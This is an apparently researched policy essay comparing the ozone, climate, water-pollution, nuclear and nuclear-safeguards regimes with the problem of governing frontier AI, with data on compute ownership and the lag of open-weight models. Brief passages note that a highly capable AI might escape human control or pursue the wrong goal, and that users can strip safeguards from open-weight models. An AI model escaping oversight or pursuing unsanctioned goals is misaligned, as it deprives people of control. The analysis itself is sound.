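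| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from 2025 emissions in the scenario with the least overshoot | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries fully keep their latest pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

If governments continue their current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100. Keeping their pledges would lower this to 2.6°C, and also meeting their net-zero targets would lower it to about 2.1°C. The gap between pledges and policies appears to have narrowed, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

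The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, as Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026) reported. President Trump has also begun to withdraw from the 1992 convention itself, which will take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Under President Biden, the country had promised to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. In 2025 its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) notes that the United States has produced nearly a quarter of all carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels since 1850.

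The US exit from the Paris Agreement may not last. Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that American lawmakers who attended COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, promised that their country would rejoin. But because the United States has left twice, it will find it harder to persuade other countries that its next pledge will outlast an election.

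COP31 ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. The final draft accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C and kept references to carbon capture, but didn't mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). In separate talks on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision, according to a Delhi think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

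Accounts of who blocked the main text differ. Sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Countries did agree on 36 other agenda items, including rules for carbon markets and further work on climate finance.

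Because these conferences decide by consensus, a single country can block a decision. One country has less power to do this under the Montreal Protocol, where a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, and the change binds every member. In practice, though, members have reached decisions by consensus.

### Few fossil fuel producers, many people who pay

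The sources of climate change are fairly concentrated when emissions are traced to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, which counts emissions this way, finds that 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024, down from 38 five years earlier. The largest, Saudi Aramco, accounted for 4.3 per cent, and the top 20 for 41.8 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning what the companies sold.

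Thirty-two companies are more than five, but still few enough to meet in one room. Their ownership makes them hard to regulate. States own 16 of the top 20, and the governments that would have to regulate these companies depend on them for revenue or energy. The five largest investor-owned companies account for only 5.5 per cent of emissions. At the UN conference in Brazil in 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 17 of the top 20 producers belong to countries that opposed it.

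A producer's share of emissions is also a poor guide to what would happen if it stopped producing. If Shell, which accounts for about 1 per cent of emissions, gave up oil and gas, other producers would probably replace much of its output. By contrast, when several large CFC makers switched to substitutes, they gave their customers an alternative to CFCs.

The European Union is trying to regulate fuel for heating and road transport at the supplier, through its second emissions trading system, ETS2. The European Commission's *About the ETS2* explains that fuel suppliers, not households or drivers, will have to monitor and report emissions. When the Commission proposed the scheme, it estimated that about 11,400 companies would be covered: 7,000 oil tax warehouses, 3,000 coal suppliers and 1,400 gas suppliers. The German environment agency Umweltbundesamt's *factsheet introduction of an emissions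 trading system* adds that a later expansion will probably raise the number.

Measurement is therefore manageable, but governments disagree over the cost. The EU has already postponed ETS2 from 2027 to 2028. The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026) reports that the prime ministers of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia asked in late November for a delay to 2030, while climate ministers from eight other countries, including Germany, opposed any delay. In October, EU ministers approved rules that double the number of extra permits the system can release when the price passes €45 a tonne, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*.

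Upstream regulation reduces the number of companies an inspector has to visit, but not the number of voters who notice the price. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so at €45 a tonne, a supplier that passed on the whole cost would add about 10 cents to the price of a litre. A home that uses 15,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year would pay about €135 more. The EU plans to spend at least €86.7 billion between 2026 and 2032, partly to protect poorer households from such costs.

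### Whether the number of producers explains the difference

The history of CFCs gives some reason to doubt that the small number of producers explains everything. Largely the same few companies made CFCs in the late 1970s, when they were fighting regulation, and in the late 1980s, when they were racing to develop substitutes, so something else must have changed their minds.

Having few producers probably did help once that had happened. A single company's change of policy could end the producers' unity, and one successful research programme could provide CFC replacements for much of the world. Falkner contrasts the producers with the industries that used CFCs, which ranged from large electronics manufacturers to small refrigerator repair shops and were too varied to coordinate. Some waited for the chemical companies to invent a replacement.

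Falkner attributes this to the producers' "technological power". Governments could set a deadline for ending CFCs, but only the companies could make it feasible. In his account, regulation and innovation reinforced each other, as the treaty gave companies the prospect of a market for substitutes, and the substitutes then allowed governments to tighten the treaty. This fits the sequence of events better than the idea that governments simply forced companies to develop the technology or waited until it was ready.

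Grundmann puts more weight on the nature of the problem. He calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, with a recognisable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, which people can manage but will keep redefining. CFCs were a small part of the economy and companies could replace them cheaply. Greenhouse gases come from energy, farming, transport and housing in every country, and nobody has proposed simply banning them. Countries can't agree on what would count as success on climate change, whereas the benchmark for ozone was a return to pre-industrial levels of atmospheric chlorine.

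The distinction is useful, but it relies partly on hindsight. The companies struggled at first to find chemicals that were neither flammable nor toxic, and a negotiator in 1986 couldn't have known how cheap the phase-out would be. A problem can also become tamer when someone invents a better product. Since Grundmann wrote, cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have made fossil fuels easier to replace in some uses.

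Barrett, whose models predict that large treaties will usually achieve little, focuses on what each country gains by joining. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) he argued that the ozone treaty worked because its trade measures and payments changed those gains. Once the treaty covered most of the market, a country that stayed out lost trade. Members could exclude it without hurting themselves much, so the threat to restrict trade was credible. The treaty's fund paid countries that would otherwise have gained too little from joining. Kyoto had no comparable way of making countries join or stay.

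The treaties also differed greatly in their costs and benefits for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits over the following generations, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had been the only country to make cuts. This made the rich countries close to what Olson called a privileged group.

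In 2000 the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. American officials had estimates like these when they decided, though many economists now think that climate damage is much greater than such models assumed, and the agency's ozone figure depends on the value it placed on lives saved far in the future. Two hundred countries facing the costs and benefits estimated for ozone might have found it easier to cooperate than five facing those estimated for Kyoto.

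Trade measures would also be harder to use for carbon. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but a steel beam looks the same whether the mill burned coal or used clean electricity. Even the ozone treaty's members gave up on banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, because they judged it impractical.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

Frontier AI has few producers for now, and private investors own most of them, as they did the CFC makers. But CFCs made up only a few per cent of DuPont's sales, so the company could stop making them without changing much as a business. A company that only develops AI is closer to Saudi Aramco, which depends on oil. A large technology company with other income could survive restrictions on AI more easily, although it may see AI as the future of all its products.

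AI is also not yet as deeply embedded in the economy as fossil fuels, and a rule on training the next model needn't take away the one people already use. Such a rule would be much less disruptive than rationing petrol. This advantage will shrink if businesses come to rely on steady improvements in AI, or if governments decide that their armies rely on them.

The benefits of acting alone are much less certain for AI than they were for ozone. A country that is home to most of the dangerous development could reduce much of the risk by itself, at least for a while. But if a foreign rival soon reached the same capabilities, the country would have given up the gains from development and still faced the danger. No government has an estimate like the one from 1988 showing that restraint is worthwhile regardless of what others do. Trade measures such as the threat to withhold advanced chips would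 weaken as more countries learned to make their own.

CFC makers could sell a substitute because their customers wanted refrigeration and light foam, which a different molecule could provide without the chlorine that destroys ozone. Whether AI has such a substitute depends on whether developers can separate what makes a model dangerous from what people pay for.

For some dangers, it seems feasible to remove the harmful capability and keep the rest of the product. Hardly any customer needs help growing a deadly virus, so a developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data or block such requests, and still sell almost the same product to almost everyone. This is the closest thing in AI to what the chemical companies called a "drop-in" substitute. However, filters sometimes block requests from legitimate researchers, and the approach works less well for an open-weight model,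 whose users can strip out the safeguards or retrain it on the missing material.

Other dangers come from the same ability that makes a model valuable. A program that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or thieves exploit them. The ability to carry out long projects without supervision makes a model useful, but might also make it dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal. Developers could sell weaker models instead, but many customers would then go to a competitor, just as CFC buyers would have kept buying from anyone allowed to sell to them. Specialised systems, such as those that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins, avoid some of these dangers, but they don't replace a general assistant, and a company can profitably sell both.

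A law could change what is profitable, as it did for DuPont. If every developer had to show that its models were safe in some specific way, a company with better methods of showing this would have an advantage. But DuPont could profit from its methods of making HFC-134a partly because it didn't give them away. AI companies often publish their safety research, which benefits society, but a company that has published its best safeguard can no longer charge rivals for it. That company would then gain from the law only if it could comply more cheaply than its rivals.

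The companies racing to replace CFCs also had some idea of where to look, because they had studied possible substitutes in the 1970s and the leading candidates were close chemical relatives of products they already made. AI developers may be in a similar position when it comes to preventing misuse of a few dangerous skills. But for highly capable systems that might escape human control, nobody has yet shown that a substitute exists that does the same work without the danger, so a deadline might either lead to the invention of one or amount to a ban.

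## Factories, farms and nuclear plants: the regulatory record

The ozone and climate treaties differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number of producers. Comparing concentrated and diffuse sources within one country is cleaner, because the courts, legislature and agencies are the same. In the United States, a sewage works and a maize field can both put nitrogen into the same river, but the law treats them very differently.

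### Permits for pipes, voluntary programmes for farms

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, any facility that discharges into a river from a pipe or other fixed outlet needs a permit that limits how much pollution it may release. The federal government also gave cities about 35,000 grants to improve their sewage works. The Act mostly left out farms, except for large feedlots. According to *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019), this was partly because few people thought farm pollution important at the time and partly because it was harder to monitor.

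The share of water readings too polluted for fishing fell from nearly 30 per cent in 1972 to about 15 per cent in 2014. Some of this decline might have happened anyway, for instance because dirty industries moved abroad. To isolate the effect of grants to sewage works, Keiser and Shapiro compared rivers upstream and downstream of the works, before and after the grants. Pollution fell for 25 miles downstream, and the effect lasted 30 years. Other researchers found that inspections and fines reduced discharges from sewage works and paper mills. But nitrates, which come largely from farms, did not decline.

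The most direct comparison comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. States must draw up pollution budgets for waters that fail their standards. For *Clean Water Act* (2013), GAO asked state officials about a representative sample of 191 budgets that were more than five years old. The officials reported that 83 per cent had met their targets for point sources, but only 20 per cent had met those for nonpoint sources. GAO estimated that fixing the damage from nonpoint pollution would take over 1,000 years at past rates of funding and restoration, according to the Water Environment Federation's *GAO Report Recommends Clean Water Act Regulate Farm Discharges* (2014).

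More recent figures are only a little better. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sampled 1,851 sites in 2018 and 2019 for its *National Rivers and Streams Assessment*. It rated 44 per cent of river miles as poor for nitrogen, with no significant change in five years, and 42 per cent as poor for phosphorus. The phosphorus figure was an improvement of about 18 percentage points, but the EPA can't yet tell whether this is a lasting trend. *US Geological Survey study shows rising nutrient loads in rivers* (Koons, 2026) describes modelling of the years 2000 to 2020, in which growth in fertiliser use in the Midwest more than offset the decline in pollution from treated sewage and other sources.

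KCUR's *Excess nutrients can lie dormant in soil for years before polluting rivers* (2026) reports that about 93 per cent of the nitrogen in Iowa's waterways comes from nonpoint sources. Ending every discharge from a pipe in the state would therefore remove only about 7 per cent of it.

The voluntary programmes may have done more than these figures suggest. In another report, GAO credits conservation practices funded by the Department of Agriculture with significant cuts in farm pollution. Heavier rain, however, washed more nutrients into rivers. In the modelling, 48 per cent of the nitrogen in American streams came from nonpoint sources and took longer than a season to reach the water, so a farmer who changes his methods now may not see cleaner water for years. This delay would also be a problem for an ambient tax, which would charge today's farmers partly for fertiliser that their predecessors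 spread.

### Why the pipes were easier

This gap has more to do with how easily pollution can be measured than with the number of sources. Permits worked reasonably well for the country's 15,000 or so municipal sewage works because each has an outlet where someone can take a sample. A field has no such outlet, so a regulator would have to put instruments across the whole of it to measure how much soil or pesticide leaves. In AERE's *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), a collection of papers from a workshop of environmental economists, John Braden and Kathleen Segerson call the inability to observe emissions the most troublesome feature of nonpoint pollution.

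However, the comparison confuses the effect of measurement with the effect of legal compulsion. The law requires sewage works to cut pollution but mostly just encourages farmers to, so the 20 per cent figure isn't evidence that binding rules on farms would fail. An inspector can see without a meter whether a farmer has left a strip of grass beside a stream or planted a winter cover crop. GAO asked Congress to reconsider the voluntary approach, but Congress had not acted by April 2017.

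Farmers have also resisted regulation effectively, even though there are many of them. Environmental groups claim in a lawsuit that the EPA reversed its position on seven polluted stretches of river in Iowa ten days after meeting the state's Farm Bureau, according to The New Lede's *EPA failing to protect Iowa from farm pollution in drinking water supplies* (2026). The Farm Bureau had opposed listing these rivers as polluted, but the timing doesn't prove that the meeting caused the reversal. The EPA declined to comment on the case.

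Leaving out farms also made clean water more expensive, because cities paid for costly improvements to their sewage works while cheaper cuts in farm pollution went unmade. *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, by Keiser and Shapiro, puts the cost of the grants at about $1.5 million for each mile of river made fit for fishing for a year. Keiser and Shapiro also report that official analyses of federal rules on surface water put total benefits at only 79 per cent of costs, whereas the benefits of air pollution rules were about twelve times their cost. They suspect that the water analyses miss some benefits, such as better health.

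### Trading between pipes and fields

If a sewage plant would have to spend $20 to remove another pound of nitrogen and a farmer could remove it for $8, the plant could pay the farmer $12 and both would gain. Several states have set up markets for such deals, but few polluters use them. GAO's *Water Pollution* (2017) counted 19 nutrient trading programmes in 11 states in 2014. Most trading took place in Connecticut, Pennsylvania and Virginia, and even there, most participating point sources, such as sewage plants, bought no credits that year. *Policy Utopias for Nutrient Credit Trading Programs with Nonpoint Sources* reports very few trades in the more than 50 American programmes that focused on nonpoint sources, such as farms.

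GAO found two main reasons. First, many sewage works face no limit on nutrients, so they have no need to buy credits. Second, nobody can be sure how much pollution a farmer has prevented, so sewage works that have to satisfy a regulator would rather buy from other works with similar permits and monitoring.

A regulator can allow for this uncertainty by requiring a margin of safety. Agri-Pulse's *Nutrient trading a limited practice, GAO finds* explains that in 2016 Pennsylvania began to require nonpoint sources to make three credits' worth of reductions for every credit they sold, and the use of these credits appears to have fallen. At that ratio, the farmer in the example above would have to spend $24 to sell one credit, so the works would do better to spend $20 on its own equipment. Geography also limits these markets. *Policy Utopias* estimates that only 5 per cent of the watersheds with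 too many nutrients are physically suitable for trading nitrogen, and 13 per cent for phosphorus.

### Acid rain and the monitored chimney

Trading worked much better where every participant had a meter. In 1990 Congress capped power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which was making rain acidic and damaging lakes and forests. The Acid Rain Program began in 1995 with 263 large generating units at 110 mostly coal-fired power stations, and expanded in 2000 to more than 2,000 units. Instruments in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. At the end of each year, a company had to hand over one permit for every ton it had emitted. A company with too few permits paid a penalty of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost permits from its next allocation.

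Power stations emitted about 15.7 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2005. By 2007, emissions had fallen below the final cap of 8.95 million tons, three years early. Compliance was nearly perfect. Before the programme began, forecasts of its eventual cost ran to several billion dollars a year, but in 2000 the economist Curtis Carlson and his colleagues estimated it at about $1 billion a year.

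Much of the saving came from switching to low-sulphur coal. Wyoming has large deposits of it, which became cheap to ship to power stations in the Midwest after the government deregulated the railways in 1980. The permits let each company choose between this coal and equipment to clean its exhaust.

The trading itself seems to have mattered less than its reputation suggests. Ron Chan and colleagues (2018) found that the programme saved power companies about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform emission standard that would have achieved the same total emissions. They also estimated that health damage that year was $2.4 billion higher than if each unit had emitted only what its own permits allowed, because trading moved pollution towards places where it harmed more people. Unlike carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide does more damage in some places than in others.

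Measurement was affordable because each unit polluted so much. The units that the programme eventually covered emitted very roughly 8,000 tons each, on average, in 1990. At a unit of that size, a monitor that cost $100,000 a year to run would cost $12.50 for each ton it measured. If the same pollution came from 16 million small boilers that each emitted one ton, monitoring would cost $100,000 a ton, far more than it would be worth. Whether measurement is worthwhile depends on its cost relative to the harm, which is one reason the number of sources matters.

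### Leaded petrol

Cars that ran on leaded petrol were small sources of this kind. Oil companies had added lead compounds to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and every car spread the lead through its exhaust. The EPA began to limit the lead in petrol in the 1970s. It could regulate a few hundred refineries instead of testing exhausts, because the lead in the exhaust was added at the refinery.

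In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the limit on lead in petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5, and in 1986 to 0.1. Refineries that could remove lead cheaply could sell their unused allowance to others for several years, which made the rapid cut less expensive. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Lead from food cans and paint also fell, but petrol was the largest contributor. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

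One rule in the same policy depended on drivers, and it worked less well. New cars from the mid-1970s had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so their owners were supposed to buy unleaded petrol. Stations fitted narrower nozzles to the unleaded pumps, and carmakers fitted matching filler pipes. But leaded petrol was a few cents cheaper, and surveys in the early 1980s suggested that the owners of roughly one car in ten were using it anyway, some after widening the filler pipe. This misuse ended once the refineries had taken out the lead.

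Refineries could also replace lead by processing the petrol further, at a cost of perhaps a cent or two a gallon, so drivers barely noticed the change. A handful of companies made the additive, which made enforcement easy but also helped them delay regulation, and they disputed the evidence of harm for decades. In 2010 Innospec, one of the last producers, pleaded guilty to bribing Iraqi officials so that Iraq would keep buying the additive.

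### Licences and inspectors for nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on licences because there is almost nothing to meter at a reactor before an accident. A company that wants to build a reactor has to show how the plant would withstand a list of possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and the NRC's engineers check its calculations. They also review the site, the emergency plans and the company's finances. The first operating licence lasts 40 years, and the company can apply to extend it. The NRC can order a plant to shut down at any time.

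At least two NRC inspectors work full time at each plant. They can go anywhere in it without notice, read its records and watch the operators at work. They usually have to move on after seven years, so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. The United States has about 95 reactors at some 55 sites, so a little over 100 resident inspectors are enough, whereas putting two inspectors on each of its 1.9 million farms would take 3.8 million people.

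The small number of plants clearly made this possible, but it is harder to prove that the inspectors made the plants safe. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with two partial meltdowns, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Three Mile Island in 1979, and neither released much radiation. This record is good, but it isn't enough to confirm that a regulator has met a goal of keeping each reactor's chance of a meltdown below one in 10,000 a year. The industry had no easy substitute for dangerous reactors, so it reduced the risk mostly by adding equipment and procedures. These made nuclear power more expensive, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead.

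Close contact between a regulator and a few large companies can lead to capture, in which the regulator starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected that parts of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio had cracked, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company expense.

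Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between government and industry. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima, a commission appointed by parliament blamed the failure to prepare on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, Tepco. Japan had few plants and inspected them regularly, but its regulator was unwilling to demand expensive changes.

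### Who pays for a nuclear accident

No power company could pay for the worst nuclear accident it might cause, and in the 1950s insurers refused to cover more than a small part of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has renewed several times, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. The Act limits the industry's liability but ensures that some money is available for compensation, and victims of a serious accident usually do not have to prove negligence.

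The owner of each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds this, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest, up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With 95 reactors, the insurance and the owners' payments provide about $16.3 billion. If damage exceeds that total, Congress has promised to consider what else to do, which could mean more public money or a further charge on the industry.

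| Who pays | Accident causing $5 billion of damage | Accident causing $100 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners together | $4.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Left for Congress to decide | Nothing | $83.7 billion |

The larger figure is realistic. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of Fukushima is now about ¥23 trillion, including about ¥15 trillion (roughly $100 billion) for compensation and cleaning up the surrounding area. Japanese law puts no limit on an operator's liability, but Tepco couldn't have paid that much, and the government had to rescue it. By contrast, claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

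The second layer resembles an ambient tax, since each owner pays for harm that any of the others might do. In the $5 billion accident, a careful company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million for another company's mistake. This gives owners a reason to watch one another, but it gives each company little reason to run its own plants more carefully, because the company at fault pays the same charge per reactor as everyone else. The fear of losing its own reactor is probably a stronger reason for a company to take care.

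After the Three Mile Island accident, the owners of US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of engineers to inspect and grade each plant. The owners feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, called them "hostages of each other". The industry had only a few dozen companies, so a chief executive whose plant got a poor grade had to face his peers. Insurers also used the grades. Farmers around a lake have a similar common interest, but they seldom have this kind of information about their neighbours.

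### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear material from a power station can also end up in a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, tries to detect this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to let the agency check their nuclear material. The agency's inspectors cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

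The method is close to bookkeeping. A state divides its nuclear industry into areas and reports what enters and leaves each of them. At intervals, the operator measures everything present, and inspectors check a sample. The difference between what the books imply and what is there is the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + R) - (S + E)$$

$B$ is the stock at the beginning, $R$ is what the area received, $S$ is what it sent away and $E$ is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 80 and finds 517 at the end, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of fresh plutonium within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon quickly.

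Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at an ordinary reactor, because the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than its records implied. Officials blamed measurement errors and losses in waste, and nobody has shown that anyone stole it. Because measurement has these limits, the International Atomic Energy Agency also uses cameras, tamper-proof seals and frequent inspections.

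Nuclear safeguards rely on the fact that a weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and give off radiation that instruments can detect. But easy detection doesn't explain why most states never tried to build a bomb. Many, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection that partly substituted for a bomb of their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered help with civil nuclear power in return for inspections.

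India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After that test, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to coordinate their export controls.

Other states joined and cheated. Until the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on an undeclared weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the agency therefore introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work, but each state can choose whether to accept it.

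Good detection doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. In 1992 chemical analyses by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. After years of negotiation, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. In Iran, inspectors knew by June 2025 of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, Iran restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was.

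## How concentrated frontier AI development is, and how fast capability spreads

A nuclear inspector starts with a list of reactors and enrichment plants. The length of a similar list for AI depends on which stage of the supply chain it covers and how capable a model must be to be included. The list also goes out of date quickly, because within a few months many companies can do what only one could do before.

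### From chip factories to users

The first stage is the most concentrated, because only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. One of its customers, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, and SMIC in China makes chips for Huawei with older machines.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has estimated who owns the chips from these five designers. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since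 2022, mostly in chips of its own design. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

Much of this is inference. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them.

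Companies that train frontier models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and instead rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval |
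|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The lists of leading AI compute owners and leading frontier developers each have five companies, but only Google and Meta are on both. OpenAI and its closest rivals together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A newcomer could therefore rent enough to repeat an older training run. Epoch calculates that 1 million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, at the same time, so one run would need only a few per cent of that capacity.

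There are too many deployers to count. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users. Many deployers also don't depend on the leading developers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programmers to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers or its partners', earned 96 per cent of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The market looks much more concentrated by revenue than by use, though part of the difference may be due to the figures covering different dates.

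### How many developers are at the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and the number of developers counted as being at the frontier depended heavily on where the cut-off was placed in Epoch AI's list.

| Lowest score that counts | Developers with such a model |
|---|---|
| 155 | At least 4: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
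| 150 | At least 6: the same four, Alibaba and Moonshot |
| 145 | At least 9: the same six, DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai |

GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so a cut-off of 150 includes every developer that could match OpenAI's best model from about nine months earlier. The scores are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but Epoch's interval runs from 148 to 159, so its true score could be below 150 or above 155. Bogaart and colleagues report that by November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 169. A cut-off of 169 would include only these two developers.

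Selecting models by training compute instead can exclude models that score higher than those it includes. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$. A threshold of $10^{25}$ therefore includes GPT-4 but excludes Kimi K2.5, which scored 22 points higher. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above this threshold, according to Longterm Wiki. A threshold of $10^{26}$ includes xAI's Grok 4 but excludes GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. Epoch marks its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, which also makes it harder to use compute to decide which developers to regulate.

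### How far open-weight models lag

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at a frontier developer and its wide availability. Part of it is fairly easy to measure, by checking how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this with the Epoch Capabilities Index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists the organisation's earlier estimates.

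Other researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag in different ways. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of cybersecurity skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis.

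| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

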